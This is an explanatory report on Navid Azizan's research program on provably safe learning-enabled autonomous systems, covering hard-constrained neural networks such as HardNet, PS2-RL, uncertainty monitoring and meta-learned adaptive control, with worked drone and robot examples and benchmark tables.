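# Navid Azizan's research program on safe and reliable learning-enabled autonomous systems

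## What the program asks of a system that learns

Navid Azizan is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His lab works on machine learning for robots, vehicles and other systems in which a rare mistake can injure someone or interrupt a service that people depend on. His MIT page, *Navid Azizan*, lists a 2020 doctorate in computing and mathematical sciences from Caltech and a postdoctoral post at Stanford, and gives his fields as machine learning, control and optimization. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a physical system, and control theorists expect proofs, for example that an autopilot will settle on its course. Machine learning researchers have mostly relied on test scores. In much of its work, the lab tries to hold learned systems to control theory's standard of proof.

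In the abstract of his 2026 National Science Foundation grant, a *CAREER* award, Azizan writes that learned components may violate constraints, fail when conditions differ from the training data, or scale poorly when many decision makers must coordinate. In *Navid Azizan*, a UC San Diego seminar listing, he gives a similar list but replaces the coordination problem with learning methods' need for large amounts of data. That need matters because a machine in a new situation has little new data to learn from.

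Good average performance does not show that a system meets these requirements. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day and succeeds in 99.99% of them still fails once a day, and the success rate does not distinguish a late parcel from a crashed drone.

### One delivery drone

For a drone that carries parcels across a city, the *state* is the set of numbers that describes its situation at one instant, such as position, velocity, tilt and perhaps battery charge. An *action* is the next command to the rotors, and the *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. In a learning-enabled system, meaning one with at least one part learned from data, the policy is often a neural network. The *dynamics* are the equations for how the state changes under an action. A heavier parcel changes the dynamics, since the same thrust lifts the drone more slowly, but it does not change the policy.

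Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, write the dynamics as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the action. The term f(x) covers what the drone would do without any command, such as coast or fall, and g(x) describes how strongly each command pushes on the state. The onboard computer reads the state at regular intervals, computes one action and holds it until the next reading. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, adjusts the policy so as to maximize a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Progress toward the address might earn the drone a reward at each step. Nothing in that sum forbids anything.

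Suppose the operator now requires the drone to stay at least two metres from any wall. The common way to teach this is with a *soft constraint*, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the drone comes too close during training. The penalty's weight sets the trade-off between clearance and speed, so the drone can still learn to come slightly too close when that saves enough time. The penalty also applies only to situations that come up in training. In *HardNet*, a paper on building limits into neural networks, Min and Azizan (2024) note that networks trained with soft methods often slightly exceed their limits even on familiar inputs, and that nothing guarantees compliance far from the training data.

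Greater accuracy does not solve this problem. If the ideal route runs exactly two metres from a wall, a network that follows it to within ten centimetres can still break the rule. More generally, Min and Azizan point out that although classical theorems show a large enough network can approximate a target function as closely as one likes, the approximation may still violate limits that the target only just meets.

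A *hard constraint* is a limit that the output must satisfy for every input. Many researchers in safe reinforcement learning impose a weaker limit that applies only to averages. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) object that the usual framework caps only the expected total of violations over a whole run. A drone could meet that cap and still hit a wall on one flight in a thousand. Li and Azizan require the limit to hold at every state the system visits.

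A system can meet a hard constraint without being useful, as a drone might by never leaving the depot. Min and Azizan give the example of a network whose output must stay below 1. A network that always produces the same number below 1 complies perfectly but has learned nothing. For a September 2026 talk at Georgia Tech, *Machine Learning with Hard Constraints*, Azizan therefore argued that "hard constraints should define what a model is allowed to do" without needlessly restricting what it can learn.

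The rule about walls concerns the drone's position, but the policy controls only its rotors. Suppose the drone is flying along a narrow alley toward a dead end at 10 metres per second and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the two-metre boundary, it hasn't yet broken the rule, but no action can prevent it from doing so. Li and Azizan call this the feasibility problem. A builder has to keep the drone out of such situations as well as out of the forbidden zone, which requires knowledge of the dynamics.

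The discussion so far has assumed that the drone knows its state. In practice it must infer the state from cameras and other sensors, often with a second neural network. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, a paper on safe control with learned perception, write the estimate as x̂ = x + e(x), the true state plus an error that is unknown at the time. If all the training images were taken in summer, the first snowfall produces an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the training data, and the error can become far larger than any seen in testing. Yun and Azizan distinguish this error from ordinary sensor noise because it comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More varied training data helps, but they think collecting data on every situation in the world is hopeless.

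An error of this kind can make a system unsafe even when its software enforces a hard constraint. If the software must keep a drone two metres from a wall but estimates that the wall is three metres farther away than it is, the drone can fly into the wall without the software detecting a violation.

### The award and its three thrusts

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made the award, number 2544396, for $659,678. MIT's *Navid Azizan Receives NSF CAREER Award* gives the project's title as "Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomy: Safe, Robust, and Scalable Data-Driven Decision-Making" and describes CAREER as the foundation's most prestigious support for early-career faculty. In the abstract, Azizan proposes to make safety and reliability "a built-in property of learning-enabled autonomy" at every level, from a single network to a controller to a large group of agents. The alternative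 is to train a system first and then test, correct or supervise it.

He divides the work into three coupled lines, or "thrusts".

Thrust 1 is hard-constrained learning. Its central tool is HardNet, which gives a neural network a final layer that moves any output breaking a constraint back into the permitted set. The project would use HardNet to train safe policies by reinforcement learning and for boundary control of physical processes spread over space. In boundary control, a controller acts only at the edges, as a heater at one wall affects the temperature of a whole room. The hard constraint there would be a Lyapunov condition, which forces an energy-like quantity to keep falling so that the process settles.

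Thrust 2 covers monitoring uncertainty while the system runs. Azizan proposes scores that engineers can add to an existing model without extensive retraining. One kind is based on neighborhood consistency, the degree to which separately trained models place an input near the same reference examples. Another compares each new input with curvature "sketches", compact summaries of how sensitive a trained network is. The scores would feed into policies that react to uncertainty, policies that avoid it, and controllers that adjust to changed conditions during operation.

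Thrust 3 extends the guarantees to many agents. It covers decentralized learning in which a group stays inside a jointly safe region, learning in which different kinds of agents share experience but each reach their own solution, and incentive schemes that keep a whole system within a limit when no one has full information. A city might need such a scheme if competing delivery firms shared a fixed number of charging points and kept their schedules private.

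The snow example shows how thrusts 1 and 2 are linked, since a constraint is only as good as the state estimate it relies on. Yun and Azizan have already combined the two in ATOM-CBF, which uses a safety filter to correct unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. As the uncertainty score rises, the filter keeps a wider margin from danger.

That paper predates the award. Azizan writes in the abstract that thrust 1 "will create" HardNet, but Min and Azizan had already presented the method in 2024. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, April 2026) extended the approach to general nonlinear constraints, which its procedure satisfies to any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions. Yun, Li and Azizan have also taken the step into reinforcement learning. They trained policies through a projection layer and report 100% safety on two tasks, one of them an aerobatic loop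 by a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state.

For thrust 2, Park, Julistiono and colleagues developed neighborhood consistency in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) and have since extended it to the case where an engineer has only one trained model. Yun and Azizan tested their adaptive margin in simulation, on a small race car and a four-legged robot. In *Meta-Learning for Adaptive Control with Automated Mirror Descent* (2024), Tang, Sun and Azizan also used simulations to test their method of adapting to an unknown disturbance such as wind.

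Thrust 3 has the widest gap between plan and publication. Li and Azizan prove that their procedure for safe cooperative learning converges when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Their deep-learning version only approximates that procedure, and in benchmark tests it reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The closest published work on shared experience is *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (2025), in which Zhang and Azizan prove that agents that differ from one another can learn from fewer samples by collaborating. Their theorem concerns the speed of learning and does not guarantee safety. The incentive schemes and the trials across robotics, transportation and building-energy testbeds are goals of the award.

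The award is best read as a plan to combine and scale up methods that mostly exist in some form. The lab's published results are evidence for individual methods under specific assumptions, but not for the combined system.

### Four questions for a builder or assessor

The National Science Foundation set a useful standard in a separate funding program, now archived, on the safety of learning-enabled systems. It required applicants to specify end-to-end guarantees clearly and precisely, and to support any claim of safety with rigorous evidence. Applied to Azizan's program, that standard comes down to four questions:

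1. Which limits must the system never break?
2. What shows, during operation, that its model is unreliable?
3. What does the system do when conditions change?
4. Does the guarantee survive the presence of other agents?

The four questions fall under three thrusts because the award places monitoring and adaptation together in thrust 2, though they are different tasks. Snow on a landing pad makes the camera's images unfamiliar. A gust of wind may change how the drone responds to a given rotor force without changing the images, so a monitor that checks only the images would miss it.

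Robustness is part of all four questions. A guarantee is robust if it still holds when one of its assumptions is somewhat wrong, and each question involves a different assumption.

A guarantee that a system will stay within its limits usually depends on an assumption about the system's dynamics. Yun, Li and Azizan prove safety for dynamics that are known and free of randomness, which excludes a drone in gusty air. A robust version of the two-metre rule would add clearance for the strongest gust the builder expects, but the drone could then no longer enter some alleys. The limits must also be compatible with one another. Min and Azizan assume that for every input at least one output satisfies all the constraints. This assumption fails in an alley three metres wide, where no position is two metres from both walls. In the 2025 MIT talk *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks*, Azizan described cases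 in which the limit is partly unknown and must be learned from data. An assessor then has to check how good the learned limit is before checking whether the network obeys it.

In perception, the assumed size of the error can be wrong. Yun and Azizan describe an earlier approach that fixes a bound on the error in advance and builds a matching margin into the controller. The bound holds for familiar data but can fail badly for unfamiliar data. Raising it for all conditions would make the drone fly too cautiously on clear days, so they let the margin grow and shrink with measured uncertainty. The guarantee then depends on the uncertainty score rising when the model is wrong. Park and colleagues caution that whether an input resembles the training data is a separate question from whether the model will handle it correctly.

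A builder who expects conditions to change can design for the worst case from the start, or let the controller learn the new conditions as it goes. In his abstract, Azizan favors online adjustment and calls worst-case design "pessimistic". Tang and colleagues use the example of a drone that films a wildfire in strong, unpredictable wind. They build on classical adaptive control, which estimates the disturbance in flight and guarantees that the drone's distance from its planned path shrinks to zero over time. This guarantee does not by itself keep the drone clear of a wall during the first seconds, while the estimate of the wind is still poor, so some worst-case margin has to cover that interval.

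Other agents break the assumption that the surroundings stay fixed while the policy acts. Two drones that are each safe alone may approach the same landing pad, where each one's room to manoeuvre depends on what the other does. Li and Azizan point out that whenever one agent revises its policy under a shared constraint, the feasible actions of all the others change. Planning for all the agents at once soon becomes impractical, because six drones with ten possible actions each have a million joint actions. Li and Azizan instead let the agents improve one at a time, inside a region that the group can keep safe. This works for a team with a common objective whose members all follow the procedure. A rival firm's drone has not agreed to follow it, so any guarantee that covers that drone must specify the range of behavior it allows for.

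## Keeping a learned controller within safety limits

The Azizan lab has a procedure for building hard safety limits into a neural network. The builder chooses the limits, writes each one as a condition on the machine's state, and converts it into a condition on the next action. The builder then adds a layer that corrects any action that fails the condition, and trains the network with that layer in place.

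### From a limit on position to a limit on action

The limit starts as a function h(x) that is zero or positive wherever the machine is allowed to be. For a drone that must stay two metres from a wall, h could be its distance from the wall minus two. The policy cannot set h directly, but the dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u determine how fast h changes under each action. A *control barrier function* is an h that turns "stay in the safe region" into a limit on the current action. Min and Azizan write the condition as

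∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the builder chooses. The allowed rate of decrease is proportional to h, so h can decrease quickly far from the boundary but must not decrease at all once it reaches the boundary. A machine that starts inside the safe region and always meets the condition never leaves it.

In an example invented for this report, a robot at position x moves at speed u toward a wall at position 10, so its dynamics are ẋ = u. With h(x) = 10 − x, the distance left, and α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. The robot may move at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away.

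For a known state x, the condition is linear in the action u, however complicated the obstacle. It has the form aᵀu ≤ b, where a and b can be computed from x. This makes it possible to correct the action with little computation.

Many machines are harder to handle because their controls set acceleration, not speed. The current action u then doesn't affect how fast the distance is changing at that instant, so u drops out of the condition. Min and Azizan faced this problem with a simulated wheeled robot. They replaced the obstacle function with its rate of change plus a multiple of its value. The new function depends on speed, which acceleration does affect, so the condition makes the robot brake before it gets close to the obstacle.

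### HardNet's projection layer

For a single constraint, the layer takes the network's raw output y and returns

y* = y − (a / ‖a‖²) · max(0, aᵀy − b)

The quantity aᵀy − b measures how far the output exceeds the limit. If it is zero or negative, the layer leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves the output to the nearest point on the boundary. Min and Azizan acknowledge that control researchers used this formula before HardNet.

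In their example, the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = [−1, x] and b = 0. At x = 1 the network produces [3, 5], which breaks the limit by 2. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, the layer subtracts [−1, 1] and returns [4, 4]. For the robot at x = 9, a and b are both 1, so the layer reduces a proposed speed of 3 to 1.

With several constraints there is in general no formula for the nearest permitted point. A computer would have to solve an optimization problem for every input, at every step of training. HardNet avoids this by giving up on the nearest point. It stacks the limits as the rows of a matrix A, each with a lower and an upper bound, and computes

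y* = y + A⁺[max(0, b_low − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_up)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The correction sets each violated row equal to its bound and leaves the values of satisfied rows unchanged. As a result, it can be larger than necessary.

The guarantee assumes that every input has a permitted output and that A has full row rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. Without full row rank, the inverse in the formula does not exist. This assumption also means that A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. For a robot with two controls, A can have at most two rows, which give four inequalities if each row uses both its upper and lower bounds.

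Min and Azizan also prove a universal approximation theorem. If plain networks can approximate any function in some class arbitrarily closely, then HardNet networks can do the same for every function in that class that obeys the constraints. The theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and that A varies continuously with them. The proof shows that the layer can increase the distance to a function that obeys the constraints by at most a fixed factor, so a good approximation stays good after correction.

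The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Training measures how small changes in the raw output affect the result. In the wall example, proposals of 3 and 3.1 both become 1, so the measured effect is zero and training gets no direction. Min and Azizan deliberately caused such a stall by training on a single data point. Either adding a second data point or raising the learning rate tenfold ended the stall. They consider the problem rare in practice, and suggest switching the layer off for the first rounds of training if it arises.

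Constraints can also make up for missing data by providing information about parts of the range that the data doesn't cover. In one test, networks learned a curve from 50 points in the middle of its range and then had to predict the whole range. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, against 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one trained with penalties. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet no longer had an advantage, with an error of 0.06 against 0.04 for the plain network.

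### The obstacle test, and what wind does to it

Min and Azizan's safety test used a simulated wheeled robot that had to approach a target while avoiding two elliptical obstacles. The cost function combined distance from the target with control effort. The conventional safety filter used for comparison starts with a simple controller that ignores the obstacles, and at each instant picks the permitted action closest to that controller's output. The figures are averages over five runs.

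| Method | Cost | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 421.92 | 157.62 |
| Soft constraints | 480.10 | 6.92 |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0 |
| Conventional safety filter | 948.32 | 0 |

HardNet's objective value (lower is better) was 8% higher than that of the soft-constrained network, which broke the safety limits, and 45% lower than that of the conventional filter, which stayed within them. The limits require more than avoiding contact with the obstacle, so a violation is not necessarily a collision. The comparison with the filter somewhat favors HardNet, because HardNet's policy had been trained to reduce the objective value, while the filter was correcting an untrained controller. A fairer comparison would have been with a trained network that had the filter added afterward, which the test did not include.

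More importantly, the controller had the exact equations of motion, and the whole test ran in simulation. If the equations leave something out, the robot can hit the wall even though every command obeys u ≤ 10 − x. Suppose an unmodelled wind pushes it toward the wall at 0.5 metres per second. At x = 9 the layer still caps the commanded speed at 1, but at that command the robot moves at 1.5. If it keeps commanding the maximum, it reaches the wall after about 1.1 seconds. If the wall were only a painted line, the robot would continue toward 10.5, where the cap is −0.5 and the backward command cancels the wind.

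Without an estimate of the wind, the builder can lower the cap to 9.5 − x, which covers any wind up to 0.5 but stops the robot half a metre short on calm days.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, saw the same kind of failure in simulated drone flights through mazes. Unlike HardNet, their layer moves each proposed acceleration into an ellipse of safe ones. After a sideways gust, some flights left the region it is supposed to keep them in, even though the layer passed on only permitted accelerations.

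### PS2-RL and the search for a way out

HardNet takes the barrier function as given, and finding a good one is often the harder job. A barrier condition may require more braking than the machine can deliver, as with the drone in the dead-end alley. HardNet's formula could not have included acceleration limits in the obstacle test. With two controls, the formula allows only two constraint rows. The two obstacles already used both, and the acceleration limits would have added two more.

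The builder needs a *control-invariant set*, a set of states that the system, once inside, can always stay in by taking some permitted action. Computing one directly usually requires checking a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a three-variable system has a million states to check, and a ten-variable system has 10²⁰.

In June 2026 Yun and colleagues published PS2-RL, short for "provably safe, yet scalable" reinforcement learning, which avoids the grid. They begin with a small region, such as the states close to a steady hover, and a simple controller that provably keeps the machine inside it. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy solely to return the machine to that region without breaking a limit. The reward for arriving after N steps is β^N, with β below 1, so faster returns earn more. The policy gets no reward if it breaks a limit on the way.

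During operation, the computer simulates the backup policy forward from the current state for a fixed time. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in the small region, the current state belongs to the control-invariant set, because the machine can stay in the set by following the backup policy. The method therefore requires no proofs about the learned backup policy. With a poor policy, fewer states pass the check, but those that do are still safe.

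A second policy then learns the task itself, and a projection layer restricts it to actions that keep the backup available. The layer must check many points along the simulated path. For the quadrotor, this produces 110 inequalities on four controls, far too many for HardNet's formula, so the layer solves a small optimization problem instead. The full calculation takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor.

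Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL in simulation on two tasks with target paths designed to leave the safe region. In the lane-keeping task, the vehicle's target path swings 2.5 metres to each side, beyond the 1.8-metre limit. In the other, the target path for a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state is a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 trials per trained policy.

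| Method | Lane: safe trials | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe trials | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Barrier-function filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Switching to a backup when needed (MPS) | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Heavy penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
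| Light penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Limit on average violations (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Limit on average violations (CPO) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The heavy penalty was nearly as safe as PS2-RL, and its worst breach of the ceiling was 4 millimetres. However, the penalty cannot provide a reason to expect the same safety from states outside the trials. On these two tasks, the practical gain from PS2-RL was mostly in accuracy, since its errors were about half as large as the penalty's. Much of that accuracy comes from the learned backup, which could recover from 84% of the sampled quadrotor states, against 60% for the hand-designed backup.

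PS2-RL's proof relies on known, deterministic dynamics, given either as equations or as a differentiable simulator. The machine must start inside the control-invariant set, and the controller must update often enough that the machine stays safe between readings. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, perception-dependent limits, and hardware tests to future work.

### Does CAffNet refute HardNet?

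In *CAffNet* (May 2026), Zhao, Lee and colleagues report that HardNet broke constraints in all three of their tests, while their own method broke none. Every test violates the full-row-rank assumption behind Min and Azizan's guarantee, so the results don't contradict it. The first test has two constraint rows for a single output, and the second has eight rows for five outputs. The third, a robot with two controls, has 13 one-sided constraints, and pairing opposite bounds still leaves eight rows. Zhao and colleagues are open about this, and chose the tests to show what happens when constraints outnumber outputs.

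A made-up example shows why HardNet fails there. Suppose one output must be at most 1 and also at most 2, written as two separate rows, and the network outputs 3. The violations are 2 and 1. The inverse in HardNet's formula does not exist, and the usual least-squares substitute subtracts half of the total violation. The result is 1.5, which is still above the limit of 1.

The tests do not contradict the theorem, but they show that HardNet's formula does not cover an ordinary robot with two controls, three obstacles and limits on its speed. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) met the same restriction in a different problem and also had to use a least-squares version.

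CAffNet handles any number of linear constraints. It goes through every combination that contains at most as many constraints as there are outputs and computes a candidate point on the boundary for each. It then discards the candidates that break any constraint and keeps the one closest to the raw output. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints. The second test has 11 one-sided constraints, which give 1,023 combinations. CAffNet took about 1,300 milliseconds on the test set and a reduced version took about 714, while HardNet took under 2.

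In HardNet++, also from the Azizan lab, Goertzen and colleagues repeat the correction and add a small damping term to the matrix so that its inverse always exists. In the made-up case, leaving the damping aside, repeated corrections take the output from 3 to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. Further corrections bring it closer to 1 but never exactly to 1, so a builder could set the limit slightly tighter than necessary to allow for the remainder. The damping also addresses a problem with curved limits. HardNet's correction moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits already satisfied, and when those boundaries are curved, this can keep the output from ever reaching the permitted set.

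### Training with the layer or adding it later

Adding the safety layer after ordinary training would be simpler than training the policy with it, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy may then never learn to act safely by itself. A policy trained with the layer, however, may come to rely on it.

When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from a quadrotor policy trained with it, the drone broke through the ceiling in every trial. When they added the layer to a policy trained without it, every trial was safe, but the policy trained with the layer had tracking errors 41% to 45% lower. They ran this comparison on the best of their ten trained policies, which probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it typically is. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer after training, their robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal.

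Theory supports training with a filter, at least in an ideal case. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy trained and deployed with the same perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible control-invariant set. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise argues for using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid being overridden. Real filters are rarely perfect, however. *FAITH* (2026) has a similar equivalence result but cautions that it doesn't guarantee the performance of the deployed controller, whose learned filter is only an approximation. The theorem also describes the end point of training, which a builder with limited data may never reach.

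The November 2026 drone study by Findeisen and colleagues suggests that whether it is better to train a policy with the safety layer or add the layer afterward depends on the amount of training data. Their policies learned by imitating an expert controller that had a map of the maze. Each combination of policy and layer then flew 108 times through narrow mazes it had not seen. With 10,000 training examples, the policy trained with the layer reached the goal 102 times, compared with 60 when they added the layer afterward. With more data, adding the layer afterward worked better. The policy trained with the layer reached the goal 90 times with 20,000 examples and 96 times with the full set of about 83,000, compared with 102 both times when they added the layer afterward. No flight with the layer active touched a wall. The flights that failed ran out of time, some of them because the layer had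 cut the commanded acceleration to zero. The drone then stood still, so its sensor readings stayed the same and the policy kept outputting the same blocked action.

With 10,000 examples, the policy trained without the layer reached the goal 90 times when it flew unprotected, also without touching a wall. Adding the layer reduced that number by 30. The layer's benefit appeared only in a larger test on other mazes, where the policy hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights without the layer and in none with it.

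The two drone results probably differ because the policies were learning different things. Findeisen and colleagues' expert already obeyed the safety limits, so a policy with enough examples could learn mostly safe behavior by copying it. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor was following a path that went through the ceiling, and more practice at following that path would not have taught it to stay below the ceiling.

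## Detecting unreliable predictions and adapting to new conditions

The limit in the wall example protects the robot only if the robot has accurate estimates of its position and of how it will respond to a command. If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, the builder needs a warning when that network becomes unreliable. The builder also needs a controller that learns the wind's effects during flight if the wind can change.

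### Neighborhood consistency

Many vision systems start from a large network that someone else trained on unlabeled images. This network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and the builder trains a small second network to turn that list into an answer such as "clear landing pad". If an image's representation is poor, training the second network further may not help. In *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a representation reliable if second networks for many different tasks all give accurate answers when they use it.

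A common check on a prediction is to train several models and see whether their answers agree. This check doesn't work on representations. One network's arrangement of images may be a rotated copy of another's, so that the two assign completely different numbers to the same image and still lead to identical answers. Park and colleagues therefore compare which known images end up near the new one:

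1. Train several networks with the same algorithm and data but different random seeds.
2. Choose a set of reference images.
3. Pass the new image through each network and list the reference images whose representations are closest to it.
4. For each pair of networks, divide the number of images on both lists by the number of distinct images on the two lists together.

Suppose two networks each list five neighbors. If they share four, the lists contain six distinct images and the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share only one, the lists contain nine and the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. The full score adds up the overlaps of all pairs and divides by the square of the number of networks, which gives 1/6 and 1/36 here. This scaling does not affect how the score ranks images.

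The theory behind the score is a limit on disagreement. Suppose that in every network's representation some reference image lies within a distance ε of the new image, and that the second network's answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the variance of the answers for the new image is at most

(√2 L ε + σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers for the reference image. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the answers for the new image have a standard deviation of at most 0.19.

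A single nearby reference image is enough if the networks give similar answers for it, but nobody can tell which images meet this condition before knowing the task. According to MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed*, the researchers prepare a set of reliable reference points. But in the experiments they drew 5,000 training images at random, reasoning that an image with many shared neighbors probably has a reliable one among them.

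Park and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of three algorithms and two network sizes, and used each network's 100 nearest references. They then trained simple classifiers to tell pairs of classes apart. In the first set of tests, the networks and classifiers learned from the same collection of small photographs, either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In the second, the networks learned from TinyImageNet and the classifiers from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10. The table uses Kendall's τ to show how closely each score's ranking of the test images matched a ranking by the classifiers' performance on them. A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair of images, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

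| Score | τ, same dataset | τ, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood consistency | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Distance to the nearest reference image | −0.31 to 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.18 |
| Length of the representation vector | 0.02 to 0.38 | −0.01 to 0.25 |
| Likelihood under a fitted mixture model | −0.38 to 0.25 | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| Variance between the networks | −0.20 to 0.14 | −0.22 to 0.02 |

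Neighborhood consistency had the highest correlation in 22 of the 24 comparisons on the same dataset. On new datasets, the length of the vector, which takes almost no work to compute, beat it in 13 of 36. The main advantage of neighborhood consistency is that its correlation was never negative, since a monitor with a negative correlation would tend to flag good images and pass bad ones. Still, a τ between 0.17 and 0.42 means the score orders only about 59% to 71% of pairs correctly. That might help a drone decide how much clearance to keep, but it is too weak to be the only basis for trusting an image.

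The score also misses errors that all the networks share. If every network places a frozen pond among the same photographs of concrete landing pads, the lists overlap, the score is high, and the system reports a landing pad. The theorem allows this because it limits how far the answers differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Networks trained on the same data with the same algorithm are likely to have the same gaps. Park and colleagues did not test this case separately, but it fits their finding that, in every setting, the score correlated less with the classifiers' accuracy than with how decided their answers were.

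Training several large networks takes a lot of computation. In most settings, two networks were enough to beat the other scores, though more gave better results. The later version by Park, Julistiono and colleagues needs only one trained network.

### Curvature sketches

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents an older method that also needs only one network and works on ordinary predictions. The method measures how strongly the training data determine the network's output for a new input.

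A toy model with two weights could output w₁ times the brightness of an image plus w₂ times its snow cover. If no training image contains snow, w₂ has no effect on the model's outputs for the training data. The output for a snowy image then depends on w₂, which training never determined, and the output alone does not reveal this.

*Curvature* here means how strongly small changes in the weights alter the network's output. For an input x, a matrix F(x), called the Fisher information, records this for every pair of weights. With F_D as the average of these matrices over M training inputs, the uncertainty score is

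Unc(x) = Tr(F(x) Σ), with Σ = ½ (M F_D + I/(2ε²))⁻¹

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a setting that Sharma and colleagues fixed at 1. Σ is large for changes in the weights that the training data do not constrain. In the toy model, suppose 1,000 training images all have brightness 1 and no snow. Another such image scores about 0.0005, while an image with brightness 0 and snow cover 1 scores 1.

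For a network with a million weights, the average matrix would have a trillion entries. In one pass through the training data, the method instead multiplies this matrix by random matrices to get a much smaller summary, the *sketch*. It then keeps only the directions that matter most. Dropping the others can only raise the score, so the approximation is conservative.

Sharma and colleagues tested the score on six problems. In one, a model trained on red wines received data on white wines. In another, a network trained on clear morning images from a wing-mounted camera received images from other times of day and in other weather. The score often separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs at least as well as an ensemble of five separately trained networks did. It did less well on CIFAR-10, where the network's own output uncertainty was a better guide. Restricting the calculation to the last 15%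 of the layers improved the result, probably because early layers pick up generic features that appear in most photographs.

The award's monitoring work starts from these two methods. Neither was built for control, though Sharma and colleagues listed applying them to control as a next step in 2021.

### Learning the wind in flight

A monitor can at best report that something is wrong. To keep flying well in a new wind, the drone has to change its commands. The force of the wind depends on the drone's own velocity and tilt as well as on the weather, and adaptive control writes it as Y(x)a. Y(x) is a set of *features*, which are fixed functions of the state, and a is a list of unknown weights that differ from one wind to another. The controller keeps an estimate â of the weights and cancels the force it expects:

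u = ū − Y(x)â

where ū is the command it would give in still air.

Classical adaptive control requires an engineer to write down the features, which is hard for something like the airflow around a drone. *Control-oriented meta-learning* uses a neural network to learn them. *Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning* (2021) introduced the main idea of choosing the features that make the controller follow its path best, rather than those that best fit recorded forces.

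Tang and colleagues use flight data from several different winds to fit a separate neural network model of each wind. They then simulate the adaptive controller along many paths in each modeled wind. Training adjusts the features and the controller's settings to reduce the average tracking error, with a penalty on control effort so that the controller doesn't just push harder. The method is called "meta" because it learns at two levels. Training finds what the winds have in common, and the controller learns the particular wind during each flight. Flaherty reports in *Adaptive AI algorithm tackles strong winds* that the method needs 15 minutes of flight data.

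In flight only the estimate â changes. The usual rule is

dâ/dt = Γ⁻¹ Y(x)ᵀ s

where s combines the tracking error with its rate of change, and Γ is a matrix that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the wind pushes a drone to the right of its path, and that Y is simply 1. Then s is positive, the estimate rises, and the controller pushes harder to the left until the drone is back on course.

This rule is a form of *gradient descent*, which corrects an estimate in proportion to the slope of the error. *Mirror descent* is a larger family of rules that also rescale the correction according to the current estimate. The version in Tang and colleagues is

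dâ/dt = P⁻¹ (∇²ψ(Pâ))⁻¹ P⁻¹ Y(x)ᵀ s, with ψ(a) = Σ|aᵢ|ᵖ

where P is a matrix of gains and ∇²ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ. (The paper prints this rule with a minus sign in front, which conflicts with its own gradient rule and would drive the estimate the wrong way.) If p is 2, the rule is ordinary gradient descent. At p = 2.2, with P as the identity matrix, the same error moves a weight near 0.01 about 2.5 times as fast as a weight near 1.

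Many sets of weights can fit the force along one flight path, and p also determines which of them the rule tends toward. The best value of p isn't known in advance, so the method learns it during training, together with the features.

### What the theorem and the tests support

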